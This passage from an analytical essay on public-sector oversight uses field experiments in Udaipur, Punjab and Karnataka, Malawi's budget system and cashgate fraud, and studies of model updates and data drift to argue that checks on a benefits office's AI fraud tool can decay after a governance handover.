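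According to GAO, OMB's memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, says that data for independent evaluations should closely resemble real data and be inaccessible to the supplier. But to test a model hosted by the supplier, an office has to send its test claims to the supplier's computers. The contract therefore needs to forbid the supplier from keeping the claims or training on them, or else the office has to write new ones for each test. The contract also needs to require notice of updates, since an update can make earlier test results obsolete.

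M-25-22 tells federal agencies to include contract terms on data, intellectual property and testing. A small benefits office outside the federal government may have too little bargaining power to get these terms. It might do better to join a larger buyer's contract, but only if that buyer asked for the right terms.

A public body has the most bargaining power before it signs the supplier's contract, when it may know least about what it will need to check. If it hires governance consultants a year after buying a fraud-detection tool, they may recommend monthly tests that the supplier has no obligation to allow.

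## Checks that exist but are not enforced

An office may have all the logs it needs and a contractual right to test its fraud tool, but still leave faults uncorrected because nobody acts on the test results. Three field experiments in India and Pakistan measured how officials responded to regular evidence that health workers or inspectors were neglecting their duties. None involved AI, but they are the closest available evidence on oversight itself.

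The outsiders had not fully left in any of these experiments either. They were still supplying at least some data or support while the researchers took their measurements, but the local administration held the power to punish. The experiments therefore show what happens to a check when the host administration is responsible for enforcing it, which is only one part of what changes at a handover.

### Nurses in Udaipur

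Each public health post in rural Udaipur, in the Indian state of Rajasthan, serves about 3,600 people and has one or two nurses. A survey in 2002 and 2003 found that the posts were closed 56% of the time, usually because the nurse had not come to work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an attempt by the government and a local NGO, Seva Mandir, to change this.

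Seva Mandir installed locked machines that stamped the date and time. Three times a day, a monitored nurse had to stamp and sign a register fixed to the wall of her post. Every month Seva Mandir sent the attendance figures to the health administration, which paid the nurses. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month was to lose pay for each absence. If she did so in a second month, the government was to suspend her.

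Among posts with a single nurse, Seva Mandir monitored 33, chosen at random, and left 39 unmonitored for comparison. It monitored only on Mondays, when every nurse had orders to be at her post. Field officers then made unannounced visits to check attendance. From May to October 2006, they found the nurse present on 59% of Monday visits to monitored posts and 30% of those to unmonitored posts. From November to the following June, the figure was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, the monitored nurses were present less often than the unmonitored ones, at about 25% compared with 35%.

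The size of the early gain is uncertain because it rests on 146 visits, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −1 to 57 percentage points. Visits on all days of the week give a more precise estimate of 24 points, with an interval of 6 to 43, so the monitoring very probably worked at first. A parallel experiment at posts with two nurses, where Seva Mandir monitored the more recently hired nurse three days a week, also ended with no difference between monitored and unmonitored posts.

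The official records show how the effect disappeared. Full-day attendance fell month by month, but recorded absences did not rise. Instead, the register showed more "exempt days" and more "machine problems". An exempt day counted as attendance because the nurse was supposedly at a meeting or doing fieldwork. Some of the broken machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, and a nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until a monitor found her at her post and replaced it.

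A nurse's supervisors at a larger health centre had to accept her exempt days. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that the number of official meetings had not increased. The growth in exempt days came from surveys, immunisation work and other fieldwork that nobody could verify. As the exemptions accumulated, fewer nurses had enough recorded absences to lose pay, and by the later months the administration was punishing very few nurses.

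The administration knew about this because Seva Mandir sent it graphs of the rising exemptions. Banerjee and colleagues attribute its inaction to pressure on officials. The head of the district had wanted the scheme, so the health officials below could hardly refuse it, but they had to face the angry nurses. Asking to cancel a scheme that only required nurses to come to work half the time would have been embarrassing, so it was easier to accept excuses. The penalties remained in force officially, but because everyone had complied on paper, the head of the district had no grounds for disciplining anyone.

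Patients put little pressure on the officials. More than three-quarters of visits to health providers in the area were to private practitioners and traditional healers, and the number of patients at the posts did not rise even when the nurses were coming to work. As a result, nurses complained to the officials about enforcement, but almost no patients complained about the lack of it.

### Inspectors in Punjab

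A similar experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, monitored the inspectors. Health inspectors there must visit every rural clinic in their area at least once a month, but before the experiment only 23% of clinics had received that month's visit. *Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of a smartphone app that replaced the inspectors' paper forms. Each report included the time, the location and a photograph of the inspector with the staff present, and went straight to an online dashboard for senior health officials.

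The researchers randomly assigned the app to 18 of 35 districts and sent their own staff to 850 clinics to check the results. After about six months, 51.9% of clinics in districts with the app had received a visit from an inspector in the previous month, compared with 25.5% in the other districts. After about a year, the figures were 33.8% and 23.5%.

The gap of 10 points after a year is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 26 points, so the app may have lost its whole effect by then or kept most of it. The decline is also uncertain, because chance would produce a drop at least this large about 8% of the time if the true effect had stayed the same.

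Even the early increase in inspections did not clearly bring more staff to work. Doctors' attendance seemed to improve under some statistical methods but not others, and other staff's attendance did not improve under any. An evaluator who counted inspections after six months would have seen that they had doubled, although patients had probably gained little.

Callen and colleagues also found the best evidence that officials do sometimes enforce a check. The dashboard marked a clinic in red if an inspector had found three or more of its staff absent, usually out of seven. Because the officials did not know the threshold, the researchers could compare clinics with three absent staff, which were marked, with clinics with two, which were not. When the researchers' staff visited 11 to 25 days later, doctors were present at 23.6% of the unmarked clinics and 41.3% of the marked ones, so the red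 mark may have raised doctors' attendance by three-quarters. Health officials told the researchers that the most likely explanation was a verbal reprimand.

This comparison covers only 130 inspection reports, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 2 to 34 points. Nobody assigned the red marks at random, so the clinics with three absentees may have differed in other ways from those with two. The researchers tried 750 combinations of delay and time window and found gains across many of them, but did not adjust their significance tests for the number of attempts. They found no sign that the marked clinics were simply recovering from an unusually bad month, though some of their checks had too little data to rule this out.

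Local politics may determine whether a reprimand has any effect. In Punjab, 44% of senior health officials said a politician had interfered within the past year when they tried to punish an employee. A red mark raised doctors' attendance by 36 percentage points in the third of constituencies with the closest elections, but had no apparent effect in the third with the least competition. Callen and colleagues call these results speculative, but they fit the explanation from Udaipur, where officials had little to fear from voters.

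The Punjab government later extended the app to the whole province, and it was still running when the researchers published their results in 2020. It had cost $17,800 to set up and only $510 a month to run. The fact that the app was still running doesn't show that inspections were kept up, since they had already fallen while it was working normally.

Evidence from Punjab's schools covers a longer period and is more discouraging. *Command and Can't Control* (Gulzar, Ladino and colleagues, 2023) studied a system that identified weak schools for senior managers over six years. It found that these flags, and the punishments that followed in practice, had no effect on schools or pupils. A later version of the paper used random variation in how strictly the system held people to account and again found a negligible effect.

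Both results can be true, because a doctor can respond to a reprimand by coming to work the next day, while a head teacher needs longer to improve pupils' learning. But six years of data on schools are better evidence of how a check performs over time than a response measured within 25 days. Nobody has tested whether health officials in Punjab still telephone the doctor after a clinic has turned red many times.

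### Fingerprint readers in Karnataka

One explanation for what happened in Udaipur is that the administration never really wanted a scheme that an NGO was helping to run. A programme in the southern Indian state of Karnataka is a test of this, because the state government came up with the idea, raised the money and developed the software before any researchers joined. *The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017) evaluated the programme.

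Researchers randomly chose 140 of 322 rural health centres to receive fingerprint readers from the government. Staff scanned a thumb when they arrived and left, and the centre sent the records to the state capital by mobile phone. Head office was to report absences to supervisors, who would deduct them from the worker's leave. The researchers made seven rounds of unannounced visits between August 2011 and November 2012.

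| Staff | Present in centres without readers | Gain with readers | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 30.9% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 4% |
| Nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists | 40.1% | 7.3 points | 18% |
| All medical staff | 37.3% | 5.5 points | 15% |
| All staff, including non-medical | 39.6% | 3.4 points | 9% |

The 15% rise in medical attendance was modest in absolute terms, from about 37% to 43%, and nearly all of it came from staff below the rank of doctor.

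The government hardly ever used the new records to punish anyone. To deduct a day of the more valuable type of leave, a supervisor had to write to the employee, wait for an explanation, write again, and persuade a director in the state capital, who then had to involve a separate accounting department. Most supervisors did not try. They approved almost every exemption that doctors requested, although the state had told them to grant exemptions rarely. Three times, the programme's director held a video conference to scold them about attendance. They apologised and promised to do better, but attendance did not change.

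Leniency was partly deliberate. A fifth of the centres had a vacant post for a doctor, and private hospitals were competing for the same people. Officials feared that strict enforcement would drive away the doctors they had, so they raised doctors' monthly exemptions from three days to five. The fear had some basis, as doctors and nurses at the monitored centres were less satisfied with parts of their jobs, and fewer new nurses, technicians and pharmacists joined those centres. *Deal with the Devil*, an earlier version of Dhaliwal and Hanna's paper, describes an implicit bargain in which governments tolerate absence to keep staff in remote posts.

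Nurses came to work more often even though the threat of punishment was empty. Most of the gain was in the early morning, and several nurses said they had started catching earlier buses. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that nurses did not want to look delinquent to their superiors. A check can evidently have some effect without enforcement, at least on people who worry about how their superiors see them.

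The final round of visits is the closest any of the three experiments came to a departure. By October 2012, the health department's leadership had been changing, the pilot was winding down, and the researchers had cut back their help with its daily running. The effect on attendance looked smaller in that round than before, but the data are too noisy to establish that it shrank. Even if it did, the data could not show which of these changes was responsible.

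The government then cancelled its plan to extend the programme across the state. *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring* presents this as a success for evidence because it saved $604,000 on equipment alone. The summary comes from J-PAL, the research network that Dhaliwal directs, and claims that overall attendance did not rise, which conflicts with the 9% gain in the published paper. The government may have given up more than it realised, since the share of babies with a low birth weight was 4.6 percentage points lower around the monitored centres, though that estimate is only borderline significant. Still, cancelling a check is more open than keeping it without enforcing it, because people could later mistake the machines for oversight.

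### What an actual handover would add

In Udaipur, Seva Mandir continued to collect the registers and send accurate reports after officials stopped acting on them. If the health administration had collected the registers itself, nobody outside it would have charted the rise in exemptions. A public body that takes over a whole function also loses this independent source of evidence, so the experiments may understate how quickly a check weakens after a real handover.

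They could also overstate it, because all three administrations were trying to change the behaviour of people who had been missing work or inspections for years and had much to lose. A public body may find it easier to maintain an inherited check that its staff already accept. The experiments also lasted less than two years, so they can't show whether officials would have revived enforcement under a new district head or after a public scandal.

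### Malawi's budget system and the cashgate fraud

Malawi's financial management information system (FMIS), which the World Bank supported through a project from 2003 to 2009, shows what can happen to controls over a longer period. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Malawi Financial Management, Transparency, and Accountability Project* (2016) reports that the system worked when evaluators returned in 2015. Ministries could report at any moment what they had budgeted, committed and spent, and managers in the health ministry used the system to track programme costs. Most of the people the project had trained were still in relevant jobs, so a loss of trained staff does not explain what went wrong.

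An FMIS can block an order that exceeds the budget only if staff enter the order before they commit the money. Spending units in Malawi often kept a separate register outside the system. Some produced the purchase order and the payment voucher at the same time, when the system could block little. Unpaid bills reached an estimated 9.2% of GDP by 2014. *Reforming Financial Management Information Systems*, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's review of projects in several countries, states the general rule that such a system benefits only the transactions officials route through it.

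In September 2013 gunmen shot the finance ministry's budget director outside his home. Within days, stories emerged that officials had colluded to steal public money. The evaluators put the theft, known as "cashgate", at about $32 million, or 0.75% of GDP. Officials had shared passwords, and users could erase entries. Auditors who made an unannounced security check after the scandal found that someone had opened the firewall to any outside connection and switched off the password controls. They warned that a similar fraud could happen.

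The software may have been weaker than the World Bank's evaluators suggest. *Malawi's Cashgate Scandal* (Andrews, 2025) describes a review, ordered by Malawi's president in 2009, which found that the system had no alerts for suspicious activity, did not block budgets that officials had already spent, and lacked proper checks on payments before officials issued cheques. The evaluators wrote that controls on commitments were in place and that the main fault lay in how people used the system. The accounts are hard to reconcile completely, although a control could exist in the software and still fail when someone tried to get round it.

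The government had a written list of the weaknesses almost four years before the scandal, but according to Andrews, nobody responded to it. The rollout continued, donors kept supporting it, and finance ministry officials called it a success.

Malawi also provides a rare measurement of an oversight function getting worse after a project closed. In 2011, two years after closure, assessors gave the country a B for how promptly auditors sent their reports to parliament. By July 2015 the reports were more than three years late. This delay made it hard for parliament to question officials about past spending, because their predecessors might have approved it. This looks like decay, but the departure of the World Bank's project team cannot fully explain it, because the Bank and other donors continued to fund related work.

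The controls failed for different reasons. A public procurement website had been down for about two years for lack of funds, although it cost only about $1,000 a month to run. More money would have restored the website, but it would not have made officials enter their orders into the FMIS before spending.

When the project closed, World Bank staff rated its outcome "moderately satisfactory", and an independent desk review gave it the same rating. Six years later, the evaluators visited the country and lowered the rating to "moderately unsatisfactory".

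The government responded by looking for new software. The evaluators warned that a replacement would take three to four years to reach the old system's level and would divert attention from enforcement. Funding became available in 2016, but in July 2020 the government was still promising to introduce the new system. Blaming the software suited everyone involved, because a ministry can buy a new system without confronting the people who bypassed the old one.

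### Isomorphic mimicry

Isomorphic mimicry means adopting the outward form of a working institution without its function. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012), in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, argue that many reforms in developing countries fail for this reason. Governments keep receiving aid and approval for changing how their organisations look, even when results don't improve, which weakens the pressure to build real ability. Bridges and Woolcock, in *How (not) to fix problems that matter*, reviewed Malawi's history of reform and found institutions that resembled those of better-performing countries but rarely worked like them.

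Donors and consultants share responsibility for unenforced checks. In a passage quoted by Devpolicy Blog (2011), Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock write that development agencies prefer to measure success by the resources they provide or the reforms a government adopts. The benefits office's governance contract has the same weakness because it pays for accepted documents whether or not anyone still uses them three years later.

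Anyone can call a failed reform mimicry after the fact, so the theory is useful only if it makes predictions. It could reasonably predict that officials will keep up the visible parts of a reform and neglect the parts that require someone inside the organisation to spend money, time or goodwill. It could also predict that a reform can spread even if it achieves nothing.

*Improving Public Sector Management at Scale?* (Karthik Muralidharan and Abhijeet Singh, 2020) evaluates a programme of this kind in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. The programme gave 1,774 randomly selected schools a thorough assessment, a detailed rating and an improvement plan, but did not change how the state rewarded or punished anyone. Schools and officials completed nearly all the assessments, and the ratings contained information about quality. Yet the programme had no effect on how the schools were run or how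 much their pupils learned. Officials still regarded it as a success, and it spread to more than 600,000 schools across India.

Both predictions hold there. The result also rules out the simplest technical explanation, that the assessments were bad. The inspectors had identified the weak schools, but nobody had a reason to act.

The other cases fit less well. In Udaipur the check had real force for six months before officials undermined it, so mimicry came only at the end of the process. An evaluator who asked for evidence of results in the sixth month would have found good evidence. Karnataka's government could have extended its modern-looking programme for show, but it cancelled the extension.

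Critics of the theory argue that an institution copied only in form can begin to work later. Philipp Krause's *Of Institutions and Butterflies*, a 2013 paper for the Overseas Development Institute, raises this possibility and asks whether such copying is necessarily bad. Devpolicy Blog's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), a favourable review of related work by Andrews and his co-authors, notes their finding that the quality of governance very rarely improves quickly. If so, a new institution that is not working after three years may just need more time.

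Malawi also offers some support for the critics. The same World Bank project paid for a personnel and payroll system that came to do much of what it was meant to do, while another system under the project did not. An audit in 2008 found 708 posts on the payroll that nobody occupied, and the government deleted them. Between 2006 and 2011, the country's score for controlling changes to the payroll rose from C to A. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors found in 2015 that dishonest officials could still add invented workers.

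An unused rule can help a later reformer. If the benefits office already has a signed procedure for stopping the fraud tool, a new director who wants to stop it does not have to negotiate one. But the procedure can also protect people who do nothing. In Udaipur, the head of the district could not discipline anyone because staff had complied on paper. In the same way, a benefits office could answer a complaint by showing its signed procedure.

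No one knows which effect is more common. Researchers could find out by identifying checks that nobody enforces two years after a project ends and counting how many work at ten years. Until someone does, the fact that an unused procedure may start to work later is a reason to keep it on file, but not to rely on it.

### A reviewer whose warnings slow the work

The benefits office could lose its oversight in the same way. Suppose its analyst is skilled, has a permanent post and can see every log. When the analyst warns of a fault in the fraud tool, the manager can pause it, and the investigators then choose claims by hand. They find about 60 frauds a month with the tool, and suppose they find 20 by hand. A month's pause therefore lowers the fraud count that the manager's superiors see by 40, while the harm to private tenants does not appear in any monthly report.

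The manager can weaken the review without dismissing the analyst or abolishing it. Suppose the office's procedure lets the manager close a warning either by fixing the fault or by recording that the office accepts the risk. In the first year the analyst raises 12 warnings, and the manager fixes nine and accepts the risk in three. In the third year the analyst again raises 12, but the manager fixes two and accepts the risk in ten. The log shows all 12 warnings closed in both years, so someone who counts closed warnings will see perfect performance, just as the Udaipur registers showed no rise in absence.

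| Udaipur health posts | Benefits office |
|---|---|
| Seva Mandir records a nurse's absence | The analyst records a fault in the tool |
| The supervisor accepts an "exempt day" | The manager accepts the risk |
| A broken machine stops the records | A broken dashboard stops the records, and nobody hurries to repair it |
| Officials face complaints from nurses | The manager faces questions about falling output |
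| Patients have mostly gone elsewhere | Tenants do not know why their payments are late |

After two years of seeing warnings closed without action, the analyst will probably adapt, and might sensibly raise only the most serious ones. The number of warnings would then fall, and the director might conclude that the tool had improved. AI registers and impact assessments can come to exist only on paper in the same way, without anyone deciding to deceive.

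This parallel is an inference from people's incentives, and no experiment on AI oversight has tested it. Its weakest point is the assumption that the warnings are right. An honest official can't dispute that a nurse is absent from her post, but a warning about an AI tool may be a false alarm. If nine of the analyst's 12 warnings are false alarms, a manager who accepts the risk in nine cases may be exercising good judgment. The rising share of accepted risks is therefore only a reason to look more closely. To tell good judgment from neglect, someone would have to check how many of the dismissed warnings were real.

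In Udaipur and Karnataka, health workers resisted checks on themselves that threatened their pay or private practices. With a fraud tool, the resistance would also come from different people: managers, whose results depend on the tool, and perhaps the supplier. The check could be easier to sustain, because a director would have to persuade one manager instead of hundreds of nurses. It could also be harder, because the person who wants the tool to keep running may be the one who decides whether to stop it.

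Benefit claimants also have fewer alternatives than the patients in Udaipur. A patient who found the health post closed could pay for a private practitioner, and most did. Someone whose housing payment is late has no other benefits office to go to, and is more likely to complain, appeal or call a journalist. This may give managers a stronger reason to take warnings seriously. But each tenant sees only a late payment, so the complaints will seem to be about ordinary delays unless somebody connects a few hundred of them to a blank rent field.

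Legal duties could help for a similar reason, but doctors in Karnataka came to work only about a third of the time even though attendance rules had existed for decades. Yearly recertification of waivers in US federal agencies should at least keep exemptions from continuing unnoticed. In Udaipur, however, officials could see the exemptions multiplying every month. A yearly review adds little if the person who signs the waiver wants the tool to keep running.

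Software could make some checks harder to ignore. The office could have the supplier make the fraud tool stop producing new lists while a serious warning is open. The manager would then have to act on the warning or record that they accept the risk. In Malawi, officials got around a similar control by doing business outside the system and entering it afterwards. A manager under pressure could avoid the block in a similar way, by telling the analyst to discuss any concerns in person before recording them as warnings.

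## When the AI system changes and its controls do not

Oversight can also fail in an office where managers take every warning seriously, nobody has left and the budget is intact. Suppose the consultants tested the fraud tool during the governance project, set the dashboard to send an alert if the tool found fewer than 45 frauds in a month, wrote the impact assessment and trained the staff. Their work fitted the tool, the claims and the way the tool was used at the time. Once any of these changes, staff can carry out every check as written and still miss a fault.

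### A new model behind the same name

Suppose the supplier replaces the model in November, and the new one normally finds 90 frauds a month instead of 60. The consultants' test results are for a model the office no longer uses. A fall from 90 to 50 would be serious, but it would not trigger an alert set at 45. The investigators' training is also out of date, because they learned to expect the old model's mistakes.

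The office may not know about the replacement. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to large AI models on what they disclose about changes. Only five documented a way for customers to stay on one fixed version. Eight published change logs, but only two flagged changes that affected safety. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. One model name, deepseek-chat, covered ten releases in 19 months. The scores cover only public information, so a large customer might learn more through its contract.

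Staying on a fixed version only delays a change of model, because suppliers retire old ones. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, though Amazon's cloud service listed it until September.

Behaviour can also change by accident. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. Customers' software still connected to the model as before. In a small trial by Chishti and colleagues, database code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but the result could be chance, because the same model can give different answers to the same request.

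The office can look for such changes by rerunning a fixed set of old claims. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes measuring the share of test cases whose outcome differs between two versions. If the office reruns 200 claims and 30 move into or out of the group it would investigate, the share is 15%. The analyst can then examine those 30 claims, since the share alone doesn't show whether the new model is worse. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, goes further and recommends repeating every pre-deployment test whenever a model is refined.

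But rerunning old claims would never reveal the rent fault, because every private tenant in the old claims has a rent figure.

### The same model with different cases

The rent fault arose without any change to the model. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* uses "dataset drift" for a change in the input data, such as a shift in laboratory values when a hospital buys new instruments. It distinguishes this from "concept drift", a change in the link between the inputs and the outcome. The new claim form caused dataset drift. Concept drift would occur if fraudsters switched to a scheme that left different traces in their claims.

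The most detailed recent evidence comes from hospitals. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. The table gives two measures of performance. The ranking score is the chance that a system gives a higher risk to a patient who later has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope should be 1, and a lower value means that the predicted risks are too extreme.

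| System | Ranking score before use | First 6 months | Later | Calibration slope before use | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk estimated from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

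The ward system still ranked patients fairly well, but its risk figures had become misleading. If its calibration slope and intercept come from the same fitted curve, a predicted risk of 80% corresponded to a real risk of about 65%. A hospital that had told staff to act at 80%, and had not changed that threshold, would now be sending them to many patients who were less ill than the rule intended.

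Missing and late data were more closely linked to the loss of calibration than changes in patients' demographics were. They also gave an earlier warning than patients' outcomes, because staff could have counted missing inputs immediately, whereas a confirmed diagnosis for the outpatient system took two to eight weeks. In the benefits office, the share of claims with a blank rent field would jump on the first day of the new form, well before the monthly fraud count fell.

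Kopanitsa's results are associations from a single organisation, and some of the decline may have another explanation. If staff respond to a warning and prevent a patient from deteriorating, a correct prediction will look like a false alarm in the records. That would make the predicted risks look too high even if the system were working as well as ever.

Performance doesn't always decline, and some declines are small. The outpatient system's ranking score fell by only 0.02. One often-quoted finding is that performance degraded in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading this as an estimate of how many deployed tools will get worse. Some losses can be repaired. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, detected changes in patients, admissions and laboratory tests without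 waiting for outcomes. Updating the model when such changes appeared significantly improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### New uses for old scores

Sometimes the model and the claims stay the same but staff find another use for the output. Suppose the housing team asks for the fraud scores and starts refusing emergency loans to anyone in the top 300. Only about 60 of those 300 are committing fraud, so up to 240 honest people could be refused a loan. That error rate was tolerable when a high score led to an investigation, but it is too high to justify refusing someone a loan.

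The impact assessment is now out of date because it never considered loans, and the housing team has had no training on the tool. Rerunning old claims through the tool would show no change. The new use would show up in administrative records, such as new user accounts outside the fraud team or fraud scores in loan files.

Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) describes an algorithm that the Dutch benefits agency has used since 2022 to find and offer help to parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. In May 2025 the national audit office warned that information from these parents could end up in fraud investigations, because staff who look for abuse could also read the advisers' notes. The article does not report that anyone used the notes in this way. The agency was still using the algorithm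 in December 2026.

### More claims and the same number of checks

The benefits office checks 20 random claims a month, so it takes about five months to find a fault that affects 1% of claims. At 10,000 claims a month, the fault will have affected about 500 claims by then. If the office takes over a neighbouring district and receives 40,000 claims a month, it will still take about five months to find the fault with 20 checks a month, but about 2,000 claims will have been affected.

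This is easy to overlook because a random sample of 20 estimates the fault rate almost equally well in both cases. To keep the harm at about 500 claims, the office would need 80 checks a month. At an hour each, that is 80 hours of work instead of 20. The office can detect the problem by tracking how many claims it decides for each one it checks.

### How quickly a control can expire

Suppose a system changes k times a year, and each change has a probability r of invalidating a particular control. If nobody renews the control, the probability that it is still valid after t years is (1 − r)^(kt). With four changes a year and a 10% risk from each, that is 0.9⁸, or 43%, after two years. The values of k and r in the table are invented.

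| Illustrative system | k | r | Valid after 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll software | 1 | 5% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| AI tool that changes yearly | 1 | 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% |
| AI tool that changes quarterly | 4 | 10% | 66% | 43% | 12% |
| AI tool that changes monthly | 12 | 10% | 28% | 8% | 0.2% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. A supplier that updates monthly may be making the same changes in smaller steps, and if each step carries about a third of the risk of a quarterly update, the overall risk is about the same. The formula also assumes that changes are independent and equally risky, but one major replacement could invalidate every control at once. k should count new claim forms and new uses as well as the supplier's updates, so even an office with a fixed model can have a high k.

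Controls that are renewed regularly have less time to go out of date. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes, but does not test, a fixed review every three or six months that covers model updates, near misses and changes in how much the AI does on its own. In the quarterly example, a control has an 81% chance of still being valid just before a six-monthly review, compared with 66% before a yearly one.

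Payroll and budget software also change, but usually more slowly and more openly. A new tax rate has a published start date, an accountant can work out the correct pay by hand, and employees check their own payslips. Chishti and colleagues point out that organisations normally test a new version of conventional software before deciding whether to adopt it, whereas a hosted AI model can change without any action by its users. An office may also lack control over conventional software if it cannot afford to change it, as happened with the Sri Lankan asset management system.

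The lessons from e-government about money, staff and enforcement still apply to AI, but e-government survival rates are probably too optimistic for AI. These rates mostly measure whether people kept a system or routine going, which is less useful if the routine is no longer valid. Suppose half of all offices still carry out a check two years after handover, and none has renewed it. About 45% of offices would have a check that is both in use and valid under the payroll values, compared with only about 22% under the quarterly AI values.

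### How people noticed the faults

The Dutch probation service used a faulty risk tool for seven years without noticing. The tool, OXREC, estimates how likely someone is to reoffend from 13 characteristics, and probation staff consider its result when they advise prosecutors and courts. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie JenV), found that the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners and gave drug problems too little weight. Both faults dated from the tool's launch in 2018.

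The inspectorate estimated that these and other flaws put about 21% of cases in the wrong risk category for general reoffending, usually one that was too low. The estimate comes from simulations of possible answers, so the share among real people could differ.

The tool had never worked properly, so this was not decay, but the probation service was poorly placed to notice decay if it occurred. The model came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and the service used it on Dutch suspects and people who had never been to prison. The developer lowered all the scores after a Dutch validation study in 2018, but nobody retrained the model or checked it regularly after that. The inspectorate did not measure how much accuracy the tool had lost as its data aged.

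Human review did not expose the faults either. Staff compared OXREC's estimate with their own and could depart from it if they gave reasons. But they heard on an internal podcast that their judgment without the tool was no better than a coin toss, which gave them little reason to trust their doubts. Inspectors found the faults in 2025 by examining the code.

They told the service's leaders in July 2025, and the service stopped using OXREC on 12 February 2026. In its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Dutch justice ministry said that a responsible pause took time to prepare because it affected many employees' daily work. The service had corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn. The ministry added that nobody can now establish whether the faults changed the advice staff gave.

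Amsterdam caught a problem much sooner. Its Smart Check model selected welfare applications for investigation, and a consultant to the city managed the pilot, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city found bias in early tests and revised the model. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained, including one against women, when the city tried the revised model on real applications. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in autumn 2024. The city was still measuring bias when it began live use. If the consultant's contract had ended with the revised model's test results, the city could have received a reassuring report about a model that was still biased.

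For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts on health AI. Most could describe a model that had failed, and in nearly all their examples someone had found the problem by chance or through an informal check. One expert recalled a laboratory system, not necessarily an AI one, that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher said the data made no sense. The interviews can't show how common such failures are, and they leave out failures that nobody found.

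### Agents that work across several systems

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using other software. Suppose the benefits office introduces one that reads a claim, looks up the rent in a housing register, checks income in a tax database and drafts a decision letter in an old case management system. The office now depends on the model and three other systems, each with its own owner. If each of the four changes twice a year, k is 8. With r at 10%, the chance that a control on the whole task is still valid falls to 43% after one year instead of two.

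Small errors also build up over a long task. If an agent takes ten steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes about 90% of tasks without an error. If an update lowers its accuracy on each step to 97%, it completes only 74% without an error. A test of single steps could easily miss that two-point drop, although the number of tasks with an error would more than double. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects its own mistakes, though some agents can.

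Public bodies may not be organised to keep up with changes to their AI systems. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies. Project teams there consulted data protection or security units when they started a project, used a new kind of data, moved to a new stage or added a feature. These occasions do not include a supplier's update or a change to another department's database. Oversight did not generally continue after approval.

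Relations between the project teams and these units were often adversarial. Some officials said teams cut back their plans before asking for approval. A team in that position also has a reason not to mention that its agent has taken on a new task.

Old systems make an agent's work harder to follow. Schmitz and colleagues warn that many public services still run partly by hand across several legacy systems, so designers of oversight tools should not assume they can observe the whole process. In the benefits office, the agent's log might record that it requested a rent figure and sent a letter, but not that a clerk had typed last year's rent into the register. With modern systems, though, an agent could leave a fuller record of each step than a human caseworker does.

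Schmitz and colleagues recommend central coordination, with the departments that use the agents doing much of the daily oversight. Staff in those departments are the most likely to recognise an implausible rent, and officials who had worked in mixed teams reported better results. But the officials also said that staff outside digital units had heavy workloads, few digital skills and little desire for extra duties. The evidence is limited. All six officials came from an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, and they mostly described oversight of earlier digital projects, so their comments about agents are closer to informed predictions than to findings.

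*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents. When a supplier releases a new model version, the organisation suspends the agent, discards its record of normal behaviour and builds a new record before putting the agent back into use. Otherwise, staff may compare the new model with the old one's behaviour, which can produce false alarms or false reassurance. With monthly updates, the benefits office would have to suspend its agent 12 times a year, and its staff would need to know how to process the claims themselves each time.

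## What audits of government AI show

Most of the evidence on what survives a handover comes from water committees, health posts and budget software. Auditors in the United States have begun to examine the oversight of AI, and their reports from 2025 and 2026 allow a first test of the explanations drawn from those older cases. None of these audits followed a governance project from the day its consultants left, so they can strengthen or weaken those explanations but can't replace the older evidence.

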